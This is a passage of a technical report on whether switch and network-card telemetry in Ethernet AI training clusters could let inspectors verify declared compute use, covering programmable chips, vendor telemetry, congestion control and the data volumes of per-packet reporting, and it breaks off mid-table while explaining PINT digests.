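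Data can only move forward, so a program cannot loop. To repeat a step four times, a programmer has to write it four times, which uses more stages. Tofino has 12 stages, and the largest Tofino 2 has 20. The P4 language has included "for" loops since 2024, but they do not add stages to any chip. P4.org's working group is still discussing whether the language or each manufacturer should set the limit on repetitions.

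A stage can do little arithmetic beyond adding, subtracting and shifting binary digits. It cannot handle fractions or do general multiplication or division. Ono and colleagues worked around these limits to fit a standard signal-processing calculation onto Tofino 2. The calculation separates slow changes in a series of readings from fast ones. To multiply a number by 3/8, their program shifts one copy two places to the right to get a quarter, shifts another three places to get an eighth, and adds the two. The full calculation on eight readings takes 12 stages. The compiler accepted the program, and Ono and colleagues calculate that it adds about 31 nanoseconds to a packet's journey.

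Memory is also scarce. Zhu and colleagues put the total on a Tofino 2 at tens of megabytes, divided among the stages. A stage cannot reach another stage's memory, and a packet can use each block of memory only once as it passes. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026), which adapts a financial forecasting program to Tofino, explains that the program therefore cannot read a register near the start of the pipeline and write a new value to it near the end. For the same reason, the monitoring program above adds the packet's length and obtains the new total in a single step.

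Several recent programs show how much monitoring fits within these limits:

| Program | Purpose | Chip | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpraySense* (2026) | Find partly broken links in networks that spread packets over many paths | Tofino 1 | 11 of 12 stages |
| *SweepSketch* (2026) | Detect attacks spread over many addresses | Tofino 2 | 12 stages and 500 of 512 kilobytes available for registers |
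| *Ofan* (2026) | Balance AI training traffic among links | Tofino 1 | 6.7 percent of the main table memory |

SweepSketch's 500 kilobytes would hold 62,500 eight-byte counters. That may be ample for a leaf switch in a training cluster, where a modest number of large flows carry most of the data. But the data plane does only part of SweepSketch's work. It updates the counts and passes on a snapshot for each packet. Control-plane software on the ordinary processor then compares the snapshots with normal levels and decides whether to raise an alarm.

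The byte counter above would probably need only three or four stages, but it would have to fit beside the host's own forwarding program, which might leave very little room.

Large Tofino chips contain four pipelines that do not share registers. If the packets of one flow pass through two pipelines, each pipeline has only part of the flow's total, and the control plane has to add the parts.

When a program is too long for one pass through the pipeline, the owner can send packets through again, which is called recirculation. This gives the program more stages, but each extra pass takes up capacity that another packet could have used. The cloud gateway in *Gryphon* (2025) goes further. Its largest tables alone would exhaust an ordinary Tofino pipeline, so it chains all four pipelines into one and adds four programmable network cards for the remaining work. This was practical because the gateway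 was short of stages and memory but had bandwidth to spare, whereas a leaf switch in an AI cluster needs all its bandwidth.

Cryptography is especially hard to run inside a switch. SHA-256, a common secure hash function, repeats a set of operations 64 times, far more than the number of stages in any Tofino. *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* gives secure hashing as an example of a task that uses recirculation. Hashing every training packet this way would consume a large part of the switch's capacity. Hashing only the reports would be more realistic, as would having the control plane sign them in batches, although signing would require the inspector to trust software on the host's processor.

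### The rise and end of Tofino

Most of these experiments use Tofino because it was the first fast switch chip that customers could program freely. Barefoot Networks, which Nick McKeown, Pat Bosshart and others founded in 2013, presented the chip in June 2016. Intel bought Barefoot in June 2019. According to The Next Platform's *Upstart Xsight Labs Raises Up The Programmable Switch Banner High*, Intel closed the switch business in January 2023 after doing little with it.

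Sales continued for another two years. In a notice dated August 7, 2024, Intel (2024) set the last order date as October 30, 2024, and the last shipment date as February 28, 2025.

Intel also opened most of the software. Anyone can now read and modify the compiler, the drivers and a software model of the chip, according to the January 2025 announcement (Chatterjee 2025, *Intel's Tofino P4 Software is Now Open Source*). An inspector could use these to compile a monitoring program independently and test it without owning a switch. The release does not make it possible to manufacture more chips.

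*FENIX* (2025), which joins a Tofino 2 to a second programmable chip to run neural networks, argues that the end of Tofino does not threaten such work because other programmable switches exist. Later research gives some reason to doubt this. *Ofan* and *SweepSketch* both use Tofino, although they appeared in the autumn of 2026, more than 18 months after the last Tofino shipment. Researchers may be using equipment they already own, but they would have more reason to change if an equally open and convenient replacement were available.

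Tofino is also too slow for large AI clusters. The fastest version of Tofino 2 handles 12.8 terabits per second, a quarter of the capacity of the Tomahawk 5 switches in the SAKURAONE cluster and an eighth of the 102.4 terabits per second of the newest chips. At 400 gigabits per second per port, a Tomahawk 5 has 128 ports and a Tofino 2 has 32. A leaf-and-spine network in which half of each leaf's ports face the servers can connect up to 8,192 GPUs with 128-port switches, but only 512 with 32-port switches. To connect more than 512 GPUs with Tofino 2, a host would need another layer of switches, which would add cables, power use and delay.

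### Programmable switches in 2026

Four chips illustrate what an owner could program, or could have had programmed, by 2026.

| Switch chip | Capacity, terabits per second | Who writes the data plane program | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Tofino 2 | 12.8 | The customer, in P4 | Last shipped in February 2025 |
| Xsight Labs X2 | 12.8 | The customer, in the chip's own instructions or in P4 with a suitable compiler | In mass production since summer 2025 |
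| Broadcom Trident 5-X12 | 16 | Broadcom or the customer, in Broadcom's NPL language | Announced in November 2023 |
| Cisco Silicon One G300 | 102.4 | Chiefly Cisco, in P4 | First systems planned for the second half of 2026 |

Xsight Labs, a company founded in 2017, offers the closest replacement for Tofino. Its X2 has 3,072 small processor cores instead of a fixed series of stages, and a core can follow a packet from arrival to departure. According to *XASM* (Ruffy and Gurevich, 2025), a long program will always compile for the X2 but may slow the switch down. This avoids a problem with pipeline chips such as Tofino. Gal Malach, Xsight's chief technical officer, told The Next Platform that adding a few lines to a program for a pipeline chip can mean reorganizing the whole program, because the resources are no longer where the program needs them. The drawback for an inspector is that a monitoring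 program could fit easily on the X2 and still reduce the host's bandwidth.

X2 customers write their own programs. In Techstrong TV's *The X Series Architecting for High Performance Scale with Xsight Labs* (2026), Ted Weatherford, a vice president at Xsight, said the company had never had to write all of a customer's code. The computer maker Oxide wrote a P4 compiler for the chip, and Xsight is developing its own. Xsight has also published the chip's instruction set, which most manufacturers keep secret. Oxide's Bryan Cantrill said in an announcement carried by Business Wire that this openness was an important reason for choosing the X2.

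However, the X2 is no faster than Tofino 2. Weatherford said Xsight deliberately built a smaller, low-power chip for installations of up to about two racks, satellites and mobile base stations. Xsight Labs (2026) announced in July that several network operators had selected its products, while the largest cloud companies were still evaluating them.

Customers can also program Broadcom's Trident line to some extent. Broadcom describes the 16-terabit Trident 5-X12 as programmable and upgradable after installation. According to Converge Digest, many customers have developed their own switch functions on the earlier Trident 4. Broadcom told The Next Platform that the Trident 5-X12 is more programmable than Tofino was. But Broadcom designed the Trident 5-X12 for switches at the top of a server rack, and its capacity is less than a third of a Tomahawk 5's. An inspector's program written for Trident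 would be no use in a cluster built from Tomahawk switches.

Cisco has the clearest example of a P4 chip that runs at the speeds large AI clusters need. Cisco says it used P4 to add Ultra Ethernet functions to the older G200, which it had designed years before the specification came out. It also added a way to trace flows in hardware. Sridharan (2025), in *Cisco Silicon One*, reports that the programmable engines can update Google's CSIG tag at full throughput. It is therefore possible to add a new measurement to a finished chip at these speeds.

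Cisco added the function in all these examples, often because customers had asked for it. Cisco's data sheets mention a P4 development environment, but this is weaker evidence of open access than exists for Tofino and the X2, for which customers have written their own programs. An inspector who wanted a monitoring program on a G300 would probably have to persuade Cisco to write it, or at least to help. The program would then come from a company that sells to the host and is subject to one government's laws, and another government might not accept that.

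Whether buyers can program NVIDIA's switch chips is less clear. The Next Platform describes the data planes of the Spectrum-3 and Spectrum-4 chips as programmable, but that may mean only that NVIDIA can program them.

A Chinese supplier would be important for any agreement that covered data centers in China. *P4 Update 2026* (Ebisawa, 2026) surveys the P4 hardware announced in the previous year and lists no Chinese chip, and neither does the P4.org review. Neither list is exhaustive, and a Chinese manufacturer could use a language other than P4 or sell only to domestic customers. Alibaba and Tencent showed interest in the technology by investing in Barefoot in 2016.

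The shortage is partly commercial. In *New Dawn of P4*, Chatterjee lists uncertain supply, confidentiality agreements and restricted development tools among the obstacles to wider use of P4, along with competition from the AI boom for the money and engineering that programmable chips need. These criticisms come from a supporter of P4 who leads network acceleration at Intel. An international agreement might change the incentives by creating demand for programmable switches, but designing and producing a fast new chip takes years.

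### Can network cards replace switches?

Programmable network cards are easier to find. Ebisawa's survey includes Intel's E2200 and AMD's Pollara 400, which both run at 400 gigabits per second, the same speed as the GPU ports in SAKURAONE. At the same meeting in Japan, the telecommunications company NTT gave a talk on running P4 on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card. Xsight's E1 handles 800 gigabits per second with 64 ordinary processor cores that can run standard Linux software.

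Other cards use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. AMD and Altera supply tools that turn P4 programs into FPGA circuits. An FPGA gives a programmer more freedom than a switch pipeline, but the cards are much slower than the best switches. One iWave FPGA card in Ebisawa's survey runs at 100 gigabits per second.

A card needs less capacity than a switch because it handles the traffic of only one server or GPU. It could run the byte counter above, and every packet in a flow would pass through it even if the switches later spread the packets over many paths. It can also do work that is impractical in a switch pipeline. For example, the E1 has dedicated hardware that can apply AES-GCM, a form of encryption that also reveals tampering, at full speed. *SweepSketch* implements its attack detector on a commercial network card as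 well as on Tofino 2, which suggests that it is feasible to move a monitoring program between the two.

A network card cannot detect which spine switch carried a packet or how long the packet waited there unless the switches supply that information through INT or a similar method. There are also many more cards than switches to check. In a cluster of 4,096 GPUs with one 400-gigabit port each, the monitored cards must cover all 4,096 ports, but 64 leaf switches with the capacity of a Tomahawk 5 could connect all the GPUs.

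The most serious weakness is that a card records only its own traffic. If the host installs a second, ordinary card in the same server, the monitored card has no record of the second card's traffic. A leaf switch would record that traffic if the second card were connected to that switch. Programmable cards are therefore a reasonable substitute for switches for counting what declared ports send, but a poor one for finding undeclared connections.

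The two could work together even in a cluster with fixed-function switches. Suppose the program on a card counts 10 terabytes sent to the network in a day, while the byte counter on the leaf port at the other end of the cable shows 12. Packet headers might explain a small difference but not two terabytes, and the inspector would know which cable and server to ask about.

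## What do the Ethernet switches in AI clusters already report?

All the switches in large AI clusters measure their own traffic in some way, but few could run an inspector's program. An inspector might therefore begin with the telemetry that manufacturers already supply. Most of it is running totals that the switch reads at short intervals. Some manufacturers also offer optional records of individual packets, which the operator has to configure.

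### Telemetry on the main platforms

The table below includes two congestion signals and two common ways of exporting data. An ECN mark is a value that a switch sets in a packet's IP header when the switch's queue grows too long. A PFC pause is a message from a switch that makes the device sending to it stop briefly, so that the switch's buffer does not overflow. OpenTelemetry is an open format for streaming measurements to a collector, and gNMI is a standard interface for reading data from network equipment.

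| Platform | What it measures | When it measures | How the data leave | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Spectrum-X: high-frequency telemetry | Bytes and packets through each port, queue occupancy | Every 100 to 12,750 microseconds (default 5,000) | OpenTelemetry stream or JSON file | Operator starts each session |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-X: histograms | Queue length, delay, traffic on each port | Every 1,024 nanoseconds by default for queue length, summarized in ten ranges | OpenTelemetry, or files on the switch | Operator turns it on |
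| NVIDIA Spectrum-X: What Just Happened | Dropped packets with the reason, delay and congestion events | At each event | gNMI, or NVIDIA's NetQ software | On by default, operator can disable it |
| NVIDIA network cards | Retransmissions, packets marked for adaptive routing | Running counters | OpenTelemetry, through software on the server | Operator |
| Broadcom Tomahawk | Port, queue and buffer counters | When the operating system reads them | Through the operating system | Operator |
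| Arista in-band telemetry | A flow's path, delay at each switch, congestion | Per packet, normally on copies or probes | Inband Flow Analyzer format | Operator |
| Cisco Nexus | ECN marks, PFC pauses, drops, a congestion score | Running counters | To Cisco's Nexus Dashboard software | Operator |
| Juniper | INT measurements | Per packet, for flows on the watchlist | INT reports, in any of the three INT modes | Operator, with one configuration command |
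| SONiC | Port and queue counters, sampled packets | Port counters every second and queue counters every ten seconds by default | gNMI, and sFlow for the samples | Operator |

The counters include every packet. If a collector misses a reading, it loses some timing detail, but the next total still includes the bytes sent in the meantime. With sFlow sampling, by contrast, a switch that copies one packet in several hundred thousand records nothing about the others.

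NVIDIA publishes the most detail. According to *High Frequency Telemetry*, a guide to NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux operating system, Spectrum-4 and later switches can record how many bytes pass through each port in each interval, which is five milliseconds by default. In the Llama example, exchanging gradients kept a 400-gigabit port busy for a quarter of a second, so the default setting would give about 50 readings, enough to show when the exchange began and ended. But a single reading could combine dozens of shorter flows. Khashab and colleagues note that with 800 gigabits per second for each GPU, a flow of up to tens of megabytes can finish in roughly 100 microseconds.

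The operator can shorten the interval to 100 microseconds, but NVIDIA estimates that one counter on one port then produces about 90 megabytes of data in ten seconds. That is 100,000 readings of about 900 bytes each, and most of each reading is labels and formatting around one number.

NVIDIA designed high-frequency telemetry for short investigations, not for the months of continuous readings an inspector might want. A streaming session lasts at most an hour, after which the operator has to turn the export off and on again. When the switch saves its readings to a file instead, the default session is 20 seconds, and the switch keeps the file only until the next session or reboot. The feature also doesn't work on ports that use eight electrical lanes unless the operator splits them into smaller ports.

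Histograms are more compact. NVIDIA's *ASIC Monitoring* explains that the switch checks the length of a queue about a million times a second and counts how often it falls into each of ten ranges. A report might show that a queue held between 960 and 2,495 bytes in 125 of the checks made in one second. Software can collect the ten counts once a second or less often. The counts show whether congestion is common, but not whether it came in one long episode or at regular intervals. An inspector looking for the repeated exchanges of a training run would need that timing, so a coarse series of byte counts would be more useful than a very fine histogram.

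Neither type of record shows which servers exchanged the data. That information has to come from packet headers, and the products that record headers do so selectively.

What Just Happened reports which packets the switch dropped and why, and on newer chips it also reports delay and congestion. NVIDIA's *Configure and Monitor What Just Happened* lists it as enabled by default under Cumulus Linux. But a healthy network drops few packets, so a large training job might leave few records, as with INT's event reports. NVIDIA's NetQ software can also analyze a single flow that the operator selects. According to its data sheet, it reports delay and buffer occupancy on every path open to that flow.

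Arista and Juniper switches can report data closer to the per-packet records described earlier. Ratnakar (2021) describes an Arista feature, based on Inband Flow Analyzer, that collects a flow's path, its delay at each switch and any congestion. Juniper's *Inband Network Telemetry* lists all three INT modes, with INT-MD as the default. A Juniper customer could instead select INT-XD, which leaves the training packets unchanged.

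Broadcom is unusual because it sells chips and other companies build the switches. The chip keeps the counters, but the switch's operating system controls how often to read them and where to send them. The same Tomahawk chip can therefore produce quite different records under SONiC than under Arista's software. In SONiC, an administrator can change the polling interval for each group of counters or turn polling off.

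Switches of the same brand can contain different chips and run different operating systems, so the brand is not a reliable guide to what a switch reports either. *AI Networking* (Torlen, 2025) presents a Cisco switch, the N9164E-NS4-O, that contains an NVIDIA Spectrum-X chip and runs either Cisco's operating system or SONiC. Another Cisco model with the same capacity contains Cisco's own G200 chip. The software also affects how What Just Happened data can be collected, since NVIDIA supports only gNMI for this under SONiC. An inspector would have to test each combination of chip, operating system and version in a cluster before relying on its records.

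### Why operators collect it

In a training run, thousands of GPUs wait for one another at every step, so one slow flow can delay them all. NVIDIA describes a simulation of training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, on conventional Ethernet, in which one step took 0.735 seconds when the job had the network to itself and 1.18 seconds when other traffic shared it. The GPUs would have spent most of the extra time waiting, at great expense.

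Faults are also routine at this scale. Khashab and colleagues, whose Spectrum-X design serves more than a million GPUs across tens of customers' clusters, treat failing links as a normal operating condition. Even dust on an optical connector can make a link drop out repeatedly. Operators have to find the bad links among hundreds of thousands of cables and disable them before they slow down the whole cluster.

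Older monitoring software read each switch's counters every few seconds or minutes, so congestion that lasted a few milliseconds barely changed the figures. Switches now stream their measurements continuously, and NetQ combines them with data from network cards, GPUs and Slurm, a widely used program that assigns jobs to servers.

NVIDIA describes how its engineers used this combination on Israel-1, one of its own supercomputers. A long language-model job should have used all the available bandwidth, but its traffic fell sharply at irregular moments. Counters on the network cards showed that the cards were resending many packets. The engineers then used the switches' error counters to trace the problem to one spine-switch port that was receiving corrupted signals. They disabled the port, and the job returned to full speed.

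NVIDIA's engineers also compare the load on parallel links. Spectrum-X spreads RoCEv2 traffic evenly among them, so an uneven load is a sign that the leaf switches are configured differently. Torlen describes administrators using Cisco's dashboard in a similar way, adjusting the congestion thresholds until normal traffic no longer causes drops.

In both of NVIDIA's examples, port totals and error counts were enough. The engineers did not need the path of each packet or a list of which servers were communicating. Since an operator can manage without records of packet paths or communicating servers, an inspector cannot assume that a well-run cluster already keeps them.

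The connection to Slurm is more promising because it lets an operator match a change in traffic to the start of a particular job on particular servers. An inspector with the same data could check whether the declared jobs account for the traffic on every port. The host would still supply each job's name and description, but the job's timing and list of servers would have to match the counters.

### Congestion control

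Switches also make measurements that servers use immediately. When several servers send to one server at once, the queue at the receiver's leaf switch grows until the senders slow down. Congestion control slows the senders, and it was one of the first large-scale uses proposed for INT.

The usual congestion control method for RoCEv2 has been DCQCN. A switch puts an ECN mark on packets when a queue passes a set length, the receiver's network card notifies the sender, and the sender reduces its rate. A mark shows that some queue on the path was too long, but not which queue or by how much, so the sender has to find a suitable rate over many rounds.

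HPCC, which Li, Miao and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities presented in 2019, replaces the mark with INT measurements. Each switch adds its queue length, the number of bytes it has sent, a timestamp and the capacity of the outgoing link. The receiver returns these values with its acknowledgment. For each link, the sender then calculates

*U* = *q* / (*B* × *T*) + *r* / *B*

where *q* is the amount of data in the queue, *B* is the link's capacity, *T* is the round-trip time without congestion and *r* is the rate at which the link is sending. The second term is the share of the link in use. The first measures the queue against the amount of data that the link can carry in one round trip. The sender takes the highest *U* on the path and adjusts its window, the amount of data it may have in transit at one time, to bring *U* to about 0.95. Aiming slightly below full capacity keeps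 the queues nearly empty.

In the INT example, the congested port on leaf 11 has 600,000 bytes in its queue and a capacity of 400 gigabits per second. If a round trip takes 12 microseconds, the link can carry 600,000 bytes in that time, so the first term is 1. The port is sending at full speed, so the second term is also 1 and *U* is 2. From this one set of measurements, each sender can work out roughly how much to cut its window. It multiplies the window by 0.95 / 2, or 0.475, and adds a small fixed amount that gradually evens out the senders' shares.

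In Li and colleagues' evaluation, HPCC shortened flow completion times by up to 95 percent compared with DCQCN and the delay-based method TIMELY. The maximum comes from favorable cases, and the test traffic represented ordinary data centers in 2019, before large language models. The result showed that INT data could be accurate and fast enough to control a network, but it did not make INT a standard part of AI clusters.

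The methods that manufacturers now describe require less from the switch. In Spectrum-X, the switches first respond to congestion by sending each packet to a less busy port. According to an August 2026 account by NVIDIA, a switch adds ECN marks only when this no longer helps and the queue continues to grow. The network cards then reduce their rate based on the marks and on probes that measure the round-trip time. Another NVIDIA article attributes the cards' fast reactions to "in-band, high-frequency telemetry data", but this is weak evidence that Spectrum-X packets carry INT measurements as in HPCC, because the August account is more specific and mentions only marks and probes. Cisco's design for AI networks, which Torlen presents, relies on ECN marks and PFC pauses.

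Khashab and colleagues give a reason for dividing the work this way. A short burst inside the network lengthens the round trip, and a sender could mistake the delay for a sign of an overloaded receiver and slow down needlessly. Spectrum-X has the switches handle such bursts within hundreds of nanoseconds and reserves the senders' slower response for congestion that rerouting cannot solve.

The Ultra Ethernet specification, first published in June 2025, offers two methods of congestion control. In one, the sender sets its rate based on ECN marks and round-trip times, much as NVIDIA's cards do. In the other, the receiver issues credits, and each sender may transmit only as much as its credits allow. A congested switch can also trim a packet by discarding the payload and forwarding the header, so that the receiver can immediately request the missing data. Version 1.1 adds Google's CSIG tag.

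None of these signals is a record that an inspector could consult later. An ECN mark or a credit affects the next few packets, and then the network card no longer needs it. Switches count marks and pauses and report the totals to dashboards such as Cisco's, but these totals show how congested a port was, not which machines were communicating with each other. A modern AI network can therefore run at full speed without producing the INT data that HPCC would have required, so an agreement that relied on that data would have to require it separately.

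### Tools for a cooperative operator

Manufacturers designed all these features to help operators find faults. An operator has no reason to hide traffic from its own engineers, so it makes sense for the same people to choose the settings, run the switches and read the results. An inspector, however, needs records that stay complete even when the host wants to hide traffic.

The commands in NVIDIA's guide let the operator choose the counters, the ports, the interval, the length of the session and the address that receives the data. A host could leave out the ports that connect an undeclared group of servers, and the remaining data would still be accurate. It could also let a session expire after an hour and restart it later. The product's design makes such gaps normal, so a gap alone would be poor evidence of cheating.

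Stopping the monitoring also leaves few traces elsewhere. NVIDIA notes that restarting the service that collects histograms and high-frequency telemetry does not disturb traffic, so a training run would continue at the same speed while nobody was recording it.

An agreement could address some of this by fixing the settings in advance. It might require byte counts from every port of every leaf switch at the default interval, with a second collection method running whenever a session restarts. SONiC's ordinary counters, which are on by default, could serve as the second method. Because they are cumulative, they would still include the traffic sent while the session was interrupted, and the inspector would lose only the pattern of that traffic.

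Clock synchronization is another setting. NVIDIA recommends the Precision Time Protocol for comparing counters from different switches, since it can keep the switches' clocks in agreement to within microseconds. Without synchronized clocks, an inspector could still compare daily totals but could not establish that a thousand ports became busy at the same moment.

The list of switches must also be complete, which is harder to ensure with newer network designs. Spectrum-X can divide an 800-gigabit card into four 200-gigabit connections, each leading to a separate network that Khashab and colleagues call a plane. The card spreads the packets of a single flow over all four, so the switches in one plane would count only about a quarter of the traffic. NVIDIA reports that OpenAI uses several planes in its Spectrum-X networks. An inspector who did not know the number of planes could underestimate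 a job's traffic by a large factor, even with accurate counters.

The existing telemetry still has the practical advantage that hosts already run it on production clusters, so they could hardly argue that collecting port counters would endanger their training runs. That objection would be stronger against per-packet INT, which many operators may never have turned on.

### How many AI clusters could Ethernet telemetry cover?

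Ethernet has quickly overtaken InfiniBand. When the market research company Dell'Oro Group began tracking the networks that connect accelerators, in late 2023, InfiniBand had more than 80 percent of the market, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). By 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of spending on switches in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026).

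Ethernet's share was about two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, the latest precise figure, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the same quarter, so the technology is not disappearing. Dell'Oro Group found that Ethernet had extended its lead in the second quarter, and its *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet sales for AI clusters more than doubled in the third.

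These shares measure spending on new switches, not the share of GPUs or clusters in operation. Clusters from 2023 and earlier are more likely to use InfiniBand, and Dell'Oro Group believes much of the InfiniBand demand in early 2026 came from upgrades to existing installations. An inspector should therefore expect to find InfiniBand in more than a third of older clusters, even if it accounts for less than a third of new purchases.

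InfiniBand switches also have telemetry. NVIDIA's switch documentation includes commands for sampling buffer histograms on individual InfiniBand ports, but the telemetry protocol is disabled by default. The inspector would need separate tools and tests for InfiniBand telemetry, and would again depend on settings that the host controls.

Scale-up links are a larger gap, because they are much faster than the scale-out network and bypass its leaf switches. In NVIDIA's racks, these links use NVLink, the company's own technology. According to a recent NVIDIA data sheet, NetQ's fault diagnosis extends to NVLink switches, so some telemetry is available from inside the rack, but it comes from a single manufacturer's equipment and software.

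Ethernet is also beginning to enter scale-up networks. Cooney (2026) reported in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* that Arista published designs for Ethernet scale-up networks in October 2026 as an alternative to NVLink, with partners that include AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft. A month later, DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) described large-scale deployment of Ethernet in scale-up networks, where proprietary links had dominated. In the clusters that operators are building now, Ethernet telemetry could therefore cover about two-thirds of scale-out networks, measured by spending, and a much smaller but growing share of scale-up networks.

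Public documentation covers less of the market than one might infer from these figures. In the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro Group ranked Celestica first in Ethernet switches for AI clusters, NVIDIA a close second, Arista third and Cisco fourth. Celestica is a contract manufacturer that builds switches for large cloud companies, which often run SONiC or their own software on them. The operators of those clusters may be the only ones who know exactly what their switches record, and an inspector would have to get the documentation from the host under inspection.

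## How much data would per-packet reporting produce?

Port counters take up little space because a switch keeps updating the same few totals, but the volume of per-packet records grows with traffic. At full load, a 51.2-terabit switch such as the Tomahawk 5 forwards about 1.56 billion packets of 4,096 bytes each second. If it sent a 100-byte report on each packet, enough for the packet's headers and several measurements, the reports would total about 156 gigabytes per second. That is 1.25 terabits per second, more than three 400-gigabit ports could carry. The switch would produce 13.5 petabytes of reports a day.

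The reports here amount to 2.4 percent of the traffic by volume, which is the size of a report divided by the size of a packet. Smaller packets raise this share quickly. Ben Basat, Antichi and colleagues (2020) note in *PINT* that network cards of the time limited RoCE packets to about a kilobyte. Packets of that size would quadruple the number of reports.

| Packet size | Load on the switch | Packets per second | Reports, gigabytes per second | Reports, petabytes per day |
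|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 100% | 1.56 billion | 156 | 13.5 |
| 4,096 bytes | 40% | 0.63 billion | 63 | 5.4 |
| 1,024 bytes | 100% | 6.25 billion | 625 | 54 |
| 1,024 bytes | 40% | 2.5 billion | 250 | 21.6 |

The amount of storage needed depends on the average load over the day, while the links and the collector need enough capacity for the peak. In a training cluster, the peak can be much higher than the average because the GPUs send data in bursts and compute in between.

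The cluster of 4,096 GPUs and 64 leaf switches in the earlier example also needs 32 spine switches of this size. If every port sends at full speed and every packet crosses two leaves and a spine, the 96 switches together produce 120 terabits of reports per second. If only the sender's leaf reports each packet, the total falls to 40 terabits per second, or 432 petabytes per day, which would fill 14,400 drives of 30 terabytes.

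### Experience on two research networks

Engineers have run per-packet telemetry on working networks, but at much lower speeds. *Deploying per-packet telemetry in a long-haul network* (Bezerra, Brito and colleagues) describes AmLight, a long-distance academic network with sites in the United States and Chile. AmLight began using INT on Tofino switches in 2020, with the measurements traveling inside the packets. A single 40-gigabit-per-second flow of 9,000-byte packets produces almost 600,000 reports per second. If the packets cross six switches, the reports take up about 1.4 gigabits per second. At sites with several reporting switches, AmLight sends the reports over a separate management network to keep them from competing with users' traffic.

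Each AmLight collector, a server with 24 processor cores, can handle up to two million reports per second. At one report per 4,096-byte packet, that would cover about 66 gigabits per second of traffic, a sixth of what one GPU's 400-gigabit port can send.

The detail was useful to AmLight's engineers. During two minutes in July 2021, INT revealed five bursts of about five seconds each, at 38 to 50 gigabits per second. The engineers read a neighboring switch's counters every 15 seconds, and those readings seemed to show only two bursts, each lasting more than 30 seconds and peaking at 13 gigabits per second.

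AmLight also keeps a "proof-of-transit" database, to which it adds an entry only when a flow's path changes. Bezerra and colleagues suggest that operators could use this history as evidence that they had met regulatory obligations, and an inspector would want similar evidence. They found that matching reports from different switches by comparing packet headers did not scale. This is a drawback of INT-XD, which otherwise suits an inspector because it leaves the packets unchanged.

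GÉANT, the organization that connects Europe's research networks, had more trouble with its testbed in Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic. An encrypted tunnel between the Czech site and the database in Poland at first limited collection to 15,000 reports per second, according to *In-Band Network Telemetry Tests in NREN Networks* (Parniewicz, Martínek et al., 2021). Removing the tunnel raised the rate to 64,000 over a single connection, and opening several connections at once raised it to about 260,000. An inspector would probably want to encrypt reports that cross the host's network, and might face a similar slowdown.

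Storage was less of a problem, because the database compressed 466.5 million records from one day into 12 gigabytes, or about 26 bytes per record. Even at 26 bytes per packet, though, the fully loaded switch in the first example would add 3.5 petabytes a day. Reading the records back was slow. A query for one second of data from a flow of 250,000 packets per second took about 50 seconds, so reading a full day of that flow would take 50 days.

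The team also had two problems that the INT specification leaves operators to solve. They could not easily synchronize the Tofino switches' clocks, so the recorded delays between sites were wrong, although the intervals between packets at a single switch were accurate. Some ordinary packets also had the same priority-field value that marked INT packets, so the collector misread them until the team restricted it to packets from known servers.

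### Faster collectors

Processing the reports can be harder than transmitting them. *Direct Telemetry Access* (Langlet, Ben-Basat and colleagues, 2022) found that Confluo, a fast collector program, used 86 percent of its processor time to organize and store reports, almost 11 times as much as it used to receive them.

Their own system moves this work to the switch next to the collector. That switch groups the reports and writes them directly into the collector's memory, as RoCEv2 does between servers. A single collector could then take in more than 90 million path records per second, up to 55 times as many as Confluo. The rate reached a billion per second for simple event reports that the collector could store one after another.

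This is a great improvement on AmLight's two million, but the example cluster sends 50 billion packets per second at full load. If each collector handled 90 million records per second, the cluster would need about 560 collectors, and they would still have to write the data from memory to persistent storage.

More recent designs try to send fewer reports. Alberro, Richart and Grampin (*INTFusion*, 2026) judge that exporting telemetry for every packet is impractical at link speeds of 100 to 800 gigabits per second. In their system, the receiving server's network card combines the INT measurements for each flow. The card reports urgent events immediately and sends the flow summaries during quieter periods. They built the system with 10-gigabit cards, so its performance at AI-cluster speeds is still unknown.

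### Selecting flows and sampling packets

The simplest way to reduce the volume is to report only the flows on a watchlist. That works for an engineer investigating one slow job, but an inspector may be looking for an undeclared job.

Sampling covers all flows but reports only a fraction of their packets. If the switch reports a random packet in every thousand, the data falls from 13.5 petabytes per day to 13.5 terabytes. The 12.6-gigabyte gradient exchange in the Llama example fills about 3.1 million packets. The switch would sample roughly 3,100 of them, and an inspector could estimate the total with a typical error of about 2 percent. But the switch would miss a 100-packet message entirely about nine times out of ten.

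Published report rates for sampling must be interpreted carefully because they depend on packet size. Langlet and colleagues estimate that a 6.4-terabit switch at 40 percent load would send 19 million reports per second if it reported one packet in 200. That figure implies the smallest packets Ethernet allows. With 4,096-byte packets, the same switch would send about 390,000 reports per second.

### PINT: a few bits in each packet

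PINT, proposed by Ben Basat and colleagues, spreads the measurements over many packets. Each packet carries a fixed-size digest, which can be as small as one bit however many switches the packet crosses. Each switch hashes the packet's identifying fields together with the switch's position on the path, and the result determines whether the switch writes to the digest. The collector uses the same hash function, so it can work out which switches wrote to a given packet.

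A switch can write to the digest in two ways. One is to overwrite it. The second switch on the path does this with probability one-half, the third with probability one-third, and so on, so every switch is equally likely to be the last to write. The collector identifies new switches quickly at first, but more slowly once it has most of the path. On a path of 25 switches with only one still unidentified, an average of 24 packets in 25 would repeat old information.

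The other way is to combine the switch's number with the digest using XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR with the same number twice restores the original value, so the collector can remove any numbers that are already known.

In the earlier INT example, the path runs from leaf 4 through spine 2 to leaf 11. We can give these switches the four-bit numbers 0100, 1110 and 1011. Every digest starts at 0000.

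| Packet | Switches that write | Digest on arrival | What the collector can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0100 | The first switch is leaf 4 |
| 2 | First | 0100 | Nothing new |
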